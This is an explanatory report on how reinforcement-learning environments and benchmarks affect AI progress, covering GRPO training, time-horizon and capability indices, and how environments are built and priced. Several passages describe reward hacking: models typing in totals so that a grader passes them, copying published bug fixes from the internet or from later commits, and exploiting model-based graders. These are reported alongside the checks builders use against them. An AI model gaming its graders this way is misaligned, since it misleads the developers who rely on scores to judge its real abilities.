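# How evaluation environments and task benchmarks affect the pace of AI capability gains

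## How environments and benchmarks enter AI training

In AI development, an environment is a software setting in which a model can act, such as a code repository, a web shop or a copy of an office program. Developers set graded tasks in these environments and train models on them by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat the better ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often built much like the training tasks, that developers and outside testers use to compare models. Both may affect how quickly AI systems gain new abilities, because models practice in environments and developers use benchmarks to find their models' weaknesses. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Some think the supply of good environments sets the pace. Others think new environments only continue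 an older trend, or that the need for so much practice on particular skills shows how far models still are from learning a job as a person does.

The models discussed here are large language models, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts enormous quantities of text well. A pretrained model can write plausible sentences about spreadsheets, and often correct formulas too. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a check that pretraining lacks, on whether a finished piece of work is right.

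Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added office work. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a copy of Excel with realistic functions and a raw dataset already loaded. It determines which actions the model can take (selecting cells, opening menus, inserting a table) and what each action does. The task is to create a pivot table, a summary that groups the raw rows and adds them up, showing revenue by region. The task comes with a grader, which compares the model's output against a reference solution. For other tasks, the grader may be a set of software tests or a second model that scores the work against a rubric.

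One spreadsheet copy can support hundreds of tasks, since each new dataset or instruction needs only a matching reference. In coding, each environment more often has a single task. The industry uses the term "environment" loosely, and some people use it to mean the whole bundle. A setting that imitates the applications, documents and colleagues of a real job is a simulated workplace.

### The training loop

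To start an attempt at the pivot table, the training software resets the spreadsheet to its starting state and passes the instruction to the model. The model outputs an action, the spreadsheet carries it out, and the model receives the new state of the program. This repeats until the work is finished or the attempt reaches a limit. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes OpenEnv, an open-source project that reduces this exchange to a few commands. "Reset" starts an episode, "step" submits an action and returns an observation, a numeric reward and a flag for whether the episode is over, and "state" can be requested during the episode.

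The software then runs the same task several more times from the same starting point. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One attempt correctly sums the revenue column by region, another sums units sold, and a third leaves out a region. The grader scores each attempt, in the simplest case with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

What happens next depends on the algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. The older standard method needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

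advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the pivot table and two of them pass. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around that mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and the update shifts probability from what the failed attempts did to what the successful ones did.

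The training software gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage, then adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift away from an earlier version of the model. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a pointless detour through the chart menu in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the step that chose the right column. The error averages out only over many attempts, and only if detours appear in failures about as often as in successes.

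Rare successes count for more because a success's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of failures to successes (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). A single pass in eight attempts therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65. That helps when the pass is genuine. But if the grader compared only the final figures, and in the one passing attempt the model typed in the totals by hand instead of building a pivot table, the update would strongly reinforce typing in totals. Getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

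Software failures can make scores misleadingly low. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, rendering timeouts and unavailable scorers returned a score of zero, the same as a bad painting. Sergio Paniego, who ran the project, changed the software to leave those attempts out of the group.

Real runs repeat the loop on a very large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes one in unusual detail. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, which made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step. Over 10,400 steps, that came to more than five million attempts. Simple rules graded them by matching the final answer in mathematics or running test cases on code. DeepSeek avoided neural-network graders for these reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large runs.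 Over the run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why difficulty matters

If all eight attempts at the pivot table fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass-or-fail scores, the size of GRPO's update on a task scales exactly with the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the attempts split evenly, 0.43 with two successes, 0.33 with one, and zero when all pass or all fail.

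A group of attempts provides no training signal when all of them succeed or all fail. The chance of this is *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G, where *p* is the pass rate (the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeed) and *G* is the number of attempts in the group. If the model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of containing no success.

| Pass rate on the task | Chance of no signal, 8 attempts | Chance of no signal, 64 attempts |
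|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which the pass rates of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, are public. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still yield none. About 11% would yield none at any group size, because the model had either always or never solved them. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem, a zero update, in training models to call software tools.

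When RL compares attempts only within a group, a group whose attempts all get the same score produces no update. A variant called DAPO discards these groups and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's small simulation, it learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Another fix scores each attempt against a constant instead of the group mean, so even a group of eight failures produces an update. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that this update slightly raises the chance of at least one success next time. RL in general therefore need not have this problem. Even so, eight failures contain no example of a correct pivot table for any algorithm to learn from.

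Task builders therefore aim for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves, and said that a task might be dropped once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Small changes to a task can greatly change its pass rate. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in a calendar-scheduling environment built by the company Turing, models succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction named the exact calendar identifiers and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. A task builder could presumably make a pivot-table task harder in the same way, by asking how the regions are doing and leaving the model to find the right columns.

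RL of this kind only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, so its results depend on pretraining. DeepSeek's run, for example, started from a 15.6% pass rate. As the model improves, its pass rate on existing tasks approaches 100% and it stops learning from them, so a developer who wants to continue training has to find harder ones.

### Three uses of one environment

Developers use the spreadsheet copy mainly for reinforcement learning (RL), but it has two other uses. A developer can collect the attempts that passed and train the model to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning. A developer can also use the environment as a benchmark by recording the model's pass rate without changing its weights. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

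Imitation requires less than RL. It needs only one good attempt at the pivot table, while GRPO needs several attempts with different scores. Imitation can also work without a reliable automatic grader if a person picks out the good attempt. A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer it, since large RL systems are hard to build. Its drawback is that the model learns nothing from the failed attempts or from how they differ from the good one. Developers often combine the two methods. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek ran a round of RL on reasoning tasks, had the model generate new attempts, and mixed the best with other material to make a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. After fine-tuning, it ran RL again.

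Benchmarks and training use the same parts, so a benchmark's format converts easily into training tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes each of METR's software tasks as a set of instructions, a field for the solution and a function that scores it. An RL task needs only these three parts. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the model a real code repository with failing tests and checks whether the tests pass afterwards. Barber and Denain list tasks of this type among the standard products for training. Someone who has built a benchmark of 100 pivot-table problems has most of what they need to produce 10,000 more, and can train a model on the new problems while keeping the original 100 for testing.

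Training on tasks of the same type as a benchmark's differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions or answers end up in the training data. When Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, they drew about 144,000 RL questions from material related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then tested on both. Scores rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. They labelled both benchmarks "in-domain" and reported gains on others too. A rise of this sort is real improvement on that type of problem, but the benchmark score alone can't establish how much the model improved on other types.

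### Two measures of progress

Single benchmarks are poor for tracking long-run progress because they tend to saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two measures are meant to avoid this problem.

METR's is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It expresses what a model can do as a length of human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task under the clock and takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times. A pivot table that took them five minutes would count as a five-minute task, however quickly a model did it. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*:

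log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, α reflects how strong the model is, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about four minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains at length how a model's time horizon can be misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and models usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks and does not apply to each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to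 the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a model with an eight-hour horizon is still far from being able to do a day's work in any office job.

The time horizon estimate also has statistical weaknesses. In the version Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026) concluded in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift horizons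 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, so the trend is considerably more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

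The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, starts from existing benchmarks and places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single capability *C*, each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above it scores 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, 1,324 of them in the original paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

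Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. As a reference point, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of about 142 scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that describing each model's capability with a single number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that labs optimise for different things. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index.

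The two measures agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. Some of that agreement may arise because both have relied largely on well-specified tasks with a clear score, the kind that developers can most easily copy for training. A rise in both is therefore weaker evidence of general progress than a rise in two unrelated measures would be.

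## How simulated workplaces are built, checked and priced

Mathematics problems are the easiest training tasks to produce in bulk, since they need an answer key and often no environment. Coding tasks need a repository with tests, which are plentiful online. Office tasks take more effort because somebody has to build a working copy of the software, fill it with believable company data and find a person who knows the job well enough to say what a good result looks like.

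Demand has moved towards office work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed for their early 2026 article still saw coding as a large market, but they expected strong growth in enterprise workflows such as filing expense reports, updating customer records or making slides from a brief. A founder said labs want office work because it is both valuable and measurable. Another interviewee said the market for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Coding tasks were changing too. Builders had started with tasks that required fixing a single bug until the tests passed, and were moving towards tasks that reflect how engineers work, with an issue tracker and an editor alongside the code.

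Barber and Denain spoke with nine of the 18 interviewees and got written answers from the other nine. Most of the interviewees presumably make, buy or use environments for a living, so they are well placed to describe how environments are made and priced, but they also stand to gain if people believe that environments matter a great deal.

### From commission to training run

Suppose a lab wants a model to make a pivot table of revenue by region as an employee would, with the request in a chat program, the data in a spreadsheet and a colleague who changes the request halfway through. To simulate this workplace, the builder first copies the applications. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes start-ups that hire overseas developers to replicate the interface of sites such as DoorDash. Others copy larger products,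 including Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, and join several copies together. In one example, the model has a code editor, a browser and a copy of Slack, and receives a Slack message midway through the job asking for a different feature.

Builders use copies because the training software has to reset the setting before every attempt and run many attempts at once, which a live website doesn't allow. Website owners may also object. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. A builder who can get the real program can instead run it in a container, an isolated package that a computer can start and discard as needed. The start-up HUD sells tools for this, including software that carries out a model's "click" or "type" commands in the program and returns the result.

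Many copies are poor. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most builders "vibe code a buggy website", meaning they have an AI write it with little checking, and that this makes a large share of the environments on offer useless. If the filter menu in the spreadsheet copy doesn't work, a model can fail the pivot-table task for a reason unrelated to its skill. It can also learn a workaround that doesn't help in the real program.

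The builder then fills the empty copy with data. A copy of Airbnb needs listings and prices, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal needs the company accounts used to calculate a five-year growth rate. For the pivot table task, the spreadsheet needs sales records and the chat program needs a conversation that leads up to the request. The conversation and the sales records have to agree, because the task may have no correct answer if the chat mentions a region that is missing from the spreadsheet.

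Software engineers usually build the environment, but Kourabi and Patel report that contracted professionals, such as finance workers, doctors and lawyers, write many of the tasks. Their contracts typically last at least three months. They write the instruction and the expected solution, and specify what earns a reward through a strict check or a rubric. The pivot table task could use both, with a strict check on the totals and a rubric for the accompanying message. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting mattered more for this work than training in machine learning. One suggested that heavy users of AI coding tools may be better than AI researchers at finding the limits of what models can do.

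The builder next has to show that the task is possible. If every model fails it, the task may be very hard, or the instruction may leave out something essential. To find out which, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution (a blind solve). If the expert succeeds, the models failed because of their own limits, and the lab can keep the task for a stronger model. If the expert fails or reaches a different answer, the author probably has to rewrite the task. The builder also runs current models on the task to check whether they pass at least 2–3% of the time, the minimum that several interviewees wanted.

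For code, developers can automate most of these steps. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks whose makers started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 public repositories. They kept only accepted changes that came with a good description of the problem and added or altered tests. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions. Software then ran the tests on the old code, applied the human programmer's fix and ran them again. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and no other test broke. About 21,300 tasks remained, under 5% of the starting number.

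For coding tasks, the accepted fix proves that a solution exists, so no one has to do a blind solve to check. Office work has no comparable public archive of requests, finished work and tests, so experts have to supply all three. Even in code, good raw material is scarce enough that Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private repositories. Developers can also get more tasks from a repository by having a model add new bugs to it.

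### Reward hacking and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In two of their examples, the model has to fix a bug in a public software project whose programmers have already fixed it. If the environment has internet access, the model can copy the published fix.

The other shortcut works without the internet. A code repository keeps a history of saved versions (commits). The task starts from the version just before the bug was fixed, but a careless builder may leave later versions in the history. The model can then open one and copy the fix. Both shortcuts pass all the tests, so training reinforces searching for an existing answer, and the model learns little about fixing bugs.

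A builder can cut off the internet and delete the later history, but has to know about the gap first. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". The builder runs models on the task, reads the attempts that passed, closes any gaps they used and runs the models again. Tools such as HUD's help by recording every action and result. A stronger model may find gaps that a weaker one missed, so a task may need to be checked again for each new generation of models. According to Barber and Denain, models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it remained buyers' top concern.

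Graders also reject good work by mistake. A grader that compares a pivot table with a reference cell by cell might fail a correct table because it lists the regions in a different order. Even careful screening can miss such faults. People had already reviewed the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

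This checking takes skilled people, and the amount of it grows with the number of tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher worried about contractors using language models to write their tasks. At one start-up, the only thing limiting revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Complaints like these underlie the argument that environments are the bottleneck in AI progress.

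Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an extreme case from China, in which a data order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price fell to 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. The suppliers did the first 5% of the items carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers have responded with ablation tests, which compare a model trained with a supplier's data to one trained without it. They permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't improve the model. Such a test can expose a bad batch, but it requires a training run and doesn't identify the faulty tasks.

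### Who builds environments, and how many there are

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers each. Older firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, have entered the same market. Their advantage is staff, or as one founder told Barber and Denain, "they have the guys". Handshake's AI business employs about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu. Mercor bought the environment start-up Deeptune in 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of enterprise applications.

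Labs also build environments themselves, which avoids a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder reported seeing much more of this recently. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants a crowded market to push prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and say it is building its own team. Google already owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail, so it has fewer office apps to copy.

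Developers report very different numbers of environments, partly because they count different things. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Alibaba reported 20,000 environments running in parallel for Qwen3-Coder, and the Chinese lab MiniMax has reported hundreds of thousands of real-world environments for its M2.5 model. A count of environments running in parallel measures computing infrastructure, since many of them may be copies of one setting. A hundred thousand code repositories with one bug each may give a model less varied practice than a few hundred office programs with many tasks each. The totals have grown, but they are a poor guide to which developer has the best training material.

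### Prices and the cost of compute

In the table below, the price of a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviewees.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
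| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The extra charge for exclusive rights is about what a supplier would lose by selling to one lab instead of four or five. Chinese prices are similar, though for a somewhat different product. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions in a program, and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work.

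The price of the software copy matters less when many tasks share it. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, while a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs buy the website copies once and reuse them for later models.

Training on a task costs money too, because the model has to attempt it many times. Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments, puts this cost at about $2,400 per task. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, but said he was unsure of the exact numbers. Mechanize has a commercial reason to favour a high figure, since expensive compute makes expensive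 tasks look like good value. Still, the gap isn't large for estimates of this kind. A thousand attempts at $2.40 each would cost $2,400, and longer tasks make each attempt more expensive.

A $1 billion budget would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, about 40 times the number of coding tasks that DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2. Greenblatt also considered spending the same money on 10 million tasks at $100 each, roughly the price of an hour of a decent engineer's time, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. The compute to train once on the million tasks would cost another $2.4 billion at Mechanize's rate and between $10 million and $1 billion at Greenblatt's. Compute could therefore cost more than twice as much as the tasks, or only 1% as much. A lab that reused the tasks for its next model would have to pay again only for compute.

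The more compute costs, the more it is worth paying for quality. Barber and Denain point out that cheap, poor tasks may waste the compute a lab spends on them. Suppose a lab is choosing between tasks at $200, some of them broken, and tasks at $2,000 that all work. At Mechanize's rate, compute adds $2,400 to each task, bringing the totals to $2,600 and $4,400, so the cheap tasks are the better buy only if more than 59% of them work. If compute costs $100 a task, the totals are $300 and $2,100, and the cheap tasks are the better buy if more than 14% work. This comparison assumes that a broken task is merely useless, but a task that rewards cheating can make the model worse, which is a reason to pay for quality even when compute is cheap.

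### Spending in 2026

The most quoted figure for the whole market dates from September 2025, when the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That figure was only one company's plan. Newer figures are firmer, but they also include other human-made training data and model testing.

Mercor's accounts are the most detailed. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and the company expected $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *The work of helping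 AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, separately gives a consistent figure of more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors, or about $1.5 billion a year.

Mercor is only one of several large suppliers, so AI developers together spend well over $1 billion a year on human-made training and testing material. The share that goes to environments is unknown. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, and notes that nobody has given a separate estimate for environments. Huxiu puts the whole Chinese budget for advanced training data at only 1 to 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million), so the two figures can both be right only if they cover different things.

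Investors expect much more growth. Foody announced in November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. The valuation of AfterQuery, another seller of training data, rose from $300 million in April to a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. Some of the investors have ties to the customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the backers of Bespoke Labs, which builds environments. These valuations reflect expectations of later sales, so they are weak evidence of how much training material labs are using now.

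Compute remains a far larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's stock-market filing, that the company's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year. At that pace, $1 billion a year for environments would be about 6% of the compute bill. That bill presumably includes the computers that answer customers' requests, and the share would be larger without them. In a similar guess published by Redwood Research in 2025, Greenblatt thought it reasonable for an AI company to put a twentieth of its total spending into environments.

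## The case that environments and benchmarks set the pace

AI developers spend far less on environments than on compute, but environments can still set the pace if compute is of little use without them. Two linked arguments support this view. The first, drawn from the history of machine learning, is that a shared benchmark speeds up research by itself, because it gives many people the same goal and shows them which methods work. The second comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments, who argue that developers will soon have far more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) than realistic tasks to use it on.

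### How shared tasks changed AI research

Early AI researchers had no agreed way to tell whether they were making progress. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of the field, gave a group of students one summer to build much of an artificial visual system. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that promises of this kind went largely unfulfilled. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, needed a way to judge progress.

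The common task framework was adopted in the late 1980s. Organisers publish a set of training examples, competing teams try to predict the same thing from them, and a referee scores each team's system on examples the team hasn't seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with much of the framework's development. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation soon made it their normal way of working.

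Suppose two speech research groups report error rates of 12% and 15%, each on its own recordings. The first group may have a better method, or it may just have clearer recordings. Once both use the same recordings, anyone can see which system makes fewer mistakes, and a funder can tell whether this year's systems beat last year's. A quick automatic score also lets a researcher make a small change, measure the effect and keep it if it helps, a practice called hill climbing. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), the speech researcher Kenneth Church saw hill climbing as a key benefit of DARPA's evaluation, since earlier evaluations had been too infrequent to allow it.

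The best-known shared task is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points, and computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Success on ImageNet also led researchers to adopt new training techniques, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

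OpenAI did something similar for RL in 2016 with Gym, a free collection of environments that ranged from simple balancing problems to Atari games and simulated robots. All of them used the same few commands, including the "reset" and "step" that OpenEnv uses today, so researchers could test a new algorithm on the same problems as everyone else with little extra programming.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of the 2010s to three habits that matured together: researchers shared their data, shared code that others could rerun at once, and competed on public challenges. Someone who read about a new result could reproduce it within minutes, change something and post a better score. Donoho thinks the decade's advances could not have come so fast without these habits. He also thinks that if deep learning hadn't taken off in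 2012, another method could have attracted the same money and talent and improved in much the same way. As evidence, he cites earlier challenges in recognising faces, fingerprints, irises and voices, in which older techniques went from poor performance to human level.

That record suggests the benefit of a challenge doesn't depend on any one technique. It doesn't show how large the benefit is, because researchers were also getting much more compute. Donoho roughly estimates that the world's computing capacity grew about 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, and that new hardware and software for machine learning added another factor of 1,000. Challenges also tend to appear in fields where success is easy to score, and those fields might have moved quickly without them.

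Donoho's argument also depends on shared code. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret, as did Netflix's $1 million contest to improve its film recommendations. He thinks such contests lose much of the benefit because the other teams learn who won but can't build on the winner's methods. Today's leading AI labs keep most of their training code, data and environments private. If Donoho is right, a public benchmark should help them less than ImageNet helped computer vision. But a large lab can recreate the conditions he describes internally, by sharing code among its own teams and running its own leaderboards.

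### Hardt's iron rule

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes machine learning as a field with very few rules. Researchers can do anything with the training data, but they have to rank their models on the test data. Hardt calls this the field's "iron rule", adapting the philosopher Michael Strevens's term for the principle that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests. In practice, a new method has to beat the best existing score before other researchers take much notice. The field gains a better method even if its inventor is wrong about why it works.

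In theory, reusing the same benchmarks shouldn't have worked for long. A test gives a fair estimate only if the test data had no influence on the model. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that repeated use of the same test data undermines the statistical guarantee behind that estimate. If a thousand researchers each try many variations and publish whatever scores best, some of the winners will just have been lucky on those test examples. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and researchers in the field reused test data on a huge scale. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and each paper may rest on many unpublished trials.

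Later experiments showed less damage than the theory suggests. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe one in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images using ImageNet's original procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. The drop was also smaller for newer models, whereas it should have been larger if researchers had been fitting their models ever more closely to the old test images. In another experiment, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it as much as possible in content. They took six well-known model designs from the ImageNet years and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next.

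These results are the best evidence for the first argument. The ImageNet score meant little outside ImageNet, but the method that won there usually won elsewhere too, so a decade of competition left the field with better methods. The results can't show how long researchers would have taken to find those methods without ImageNet. ImageNet also supplied over a million labelled training images, so some of the progress credited to the contest may have come from the data.

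Hardt is less confident about benchmarks for language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so outsiders often can't tell how much a model has trained on material like the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more of that material. Researchers can correct for this by training every model on the same material before testing, but that takes extra work. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are also unstable, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. As models surpass the people who grade them, researchers would like to use other models as judges. But when the judge is no better than the model under test, even the best statistical correction saves at most half of the human grading. Hardt's case for benchmarks is therefore stronger for the 2010s than for the present.

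### Skills without a good benchmark

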